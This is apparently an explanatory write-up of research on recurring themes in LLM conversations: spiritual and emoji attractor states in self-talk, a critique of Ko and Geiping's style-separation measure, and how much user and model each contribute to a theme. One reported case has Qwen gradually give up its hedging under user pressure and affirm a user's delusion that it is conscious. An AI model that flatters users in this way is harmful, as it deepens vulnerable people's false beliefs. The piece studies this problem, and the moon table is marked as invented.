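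Later tests found the same theme in other companies' models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual phase within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the conversations into phases, so a second judge from another company would have made the result more convincing.

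The pattern has also changed between versions of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports that 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations with itself reached the spiritual state. Roughly 60% of self-conversations by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of emoji. About 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's ended in circular discussion of being unable to stop.

An invitation to explore freely might encourage spiritual talk, so conversations with a set subject are a useful comparison. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. After removing the average effect of each topic, they found that when a model debated itself, the debate tended to end in a style recognisable as that model's. The pattern was similar when both copies had neutral roles and when they repeated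 some of the debates.

Ko and Geiping's main measure of how distinct the styles were is weaker than it looks. They treat any score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the formula can't give a score below 1, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models they list scored below 2. The better evidence is that the debates started out alike and diverged, and that repeated debates ended in similar places.

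Models also influenced each other, just as a simulated user may influence the persona it is testing. Claude Haiku tended to get its partners to comment on the discussion itself, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

### Themes that user and model build together

Starting a new conversation can show that a theme came from the old one, but not who was responsible for it. In a test conversation by Lu and colleagues, a user talks to Qwen about whether it is conscious. Qwen hedges at first, but the user keeps insisting that something more is happening, and Qwen gradually stops hedging. When the user mentions that their family is worried, Qwen replies that the user is "touching the edges of something real".

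The researchers then sent Qwen the same user messages again, but adjusted its internal state whenever it fell below a set point on the Assistant Axis. This time, Qwen did not reinforce the user's delusion. The theme therefore depended on both Qwen's internal state and the user, who had raised the subject and rejected every cautious answer. Many of the spiral personas may have developed in a similar way.

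Counting only until a theme first appears works for a theme like the sea, because someone has to mention it first. It works poorly for a belief that grows a little with each message, because the belief has no obvious starting point. Two careful readers could disagree about whether the user had asked for it, and a more precise definition wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

The auditor can still measure how much each side contributes by changing one message and generating the next reply many times. Suppose a companion character compares a user's insomnia to the moon, the user writes "I love that", and the moon appears in most of the later replies. Rerunning the conversation from that point might give these invented results.

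| What came before | Share of next replies that mention the moon |
|---|---|
| Neither side has mentioned the moon | 1% |
| The character has mentioned it and the user writes "OK" | 10% |
| The character has mentioned it and the user writes "I love that" | 60% |

Only the 1% clearly measures how often the character raises the moon unasked. The rise to 10% comes from the character's own earlier remark, and the rise to 60% from the user's praise. A single combined figure wouldn't distinguish a character that keeps raising the moon by itself from one that readily takes up whatever its user enjoys.

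The right remedy also depends on the theme. Users may want a companion that responds strongly to praise for its moon imagery. But the same responsiveness is dangerous when the theme is a user's belief that they have awakened a conscious machine, even if the user asked for that theme.
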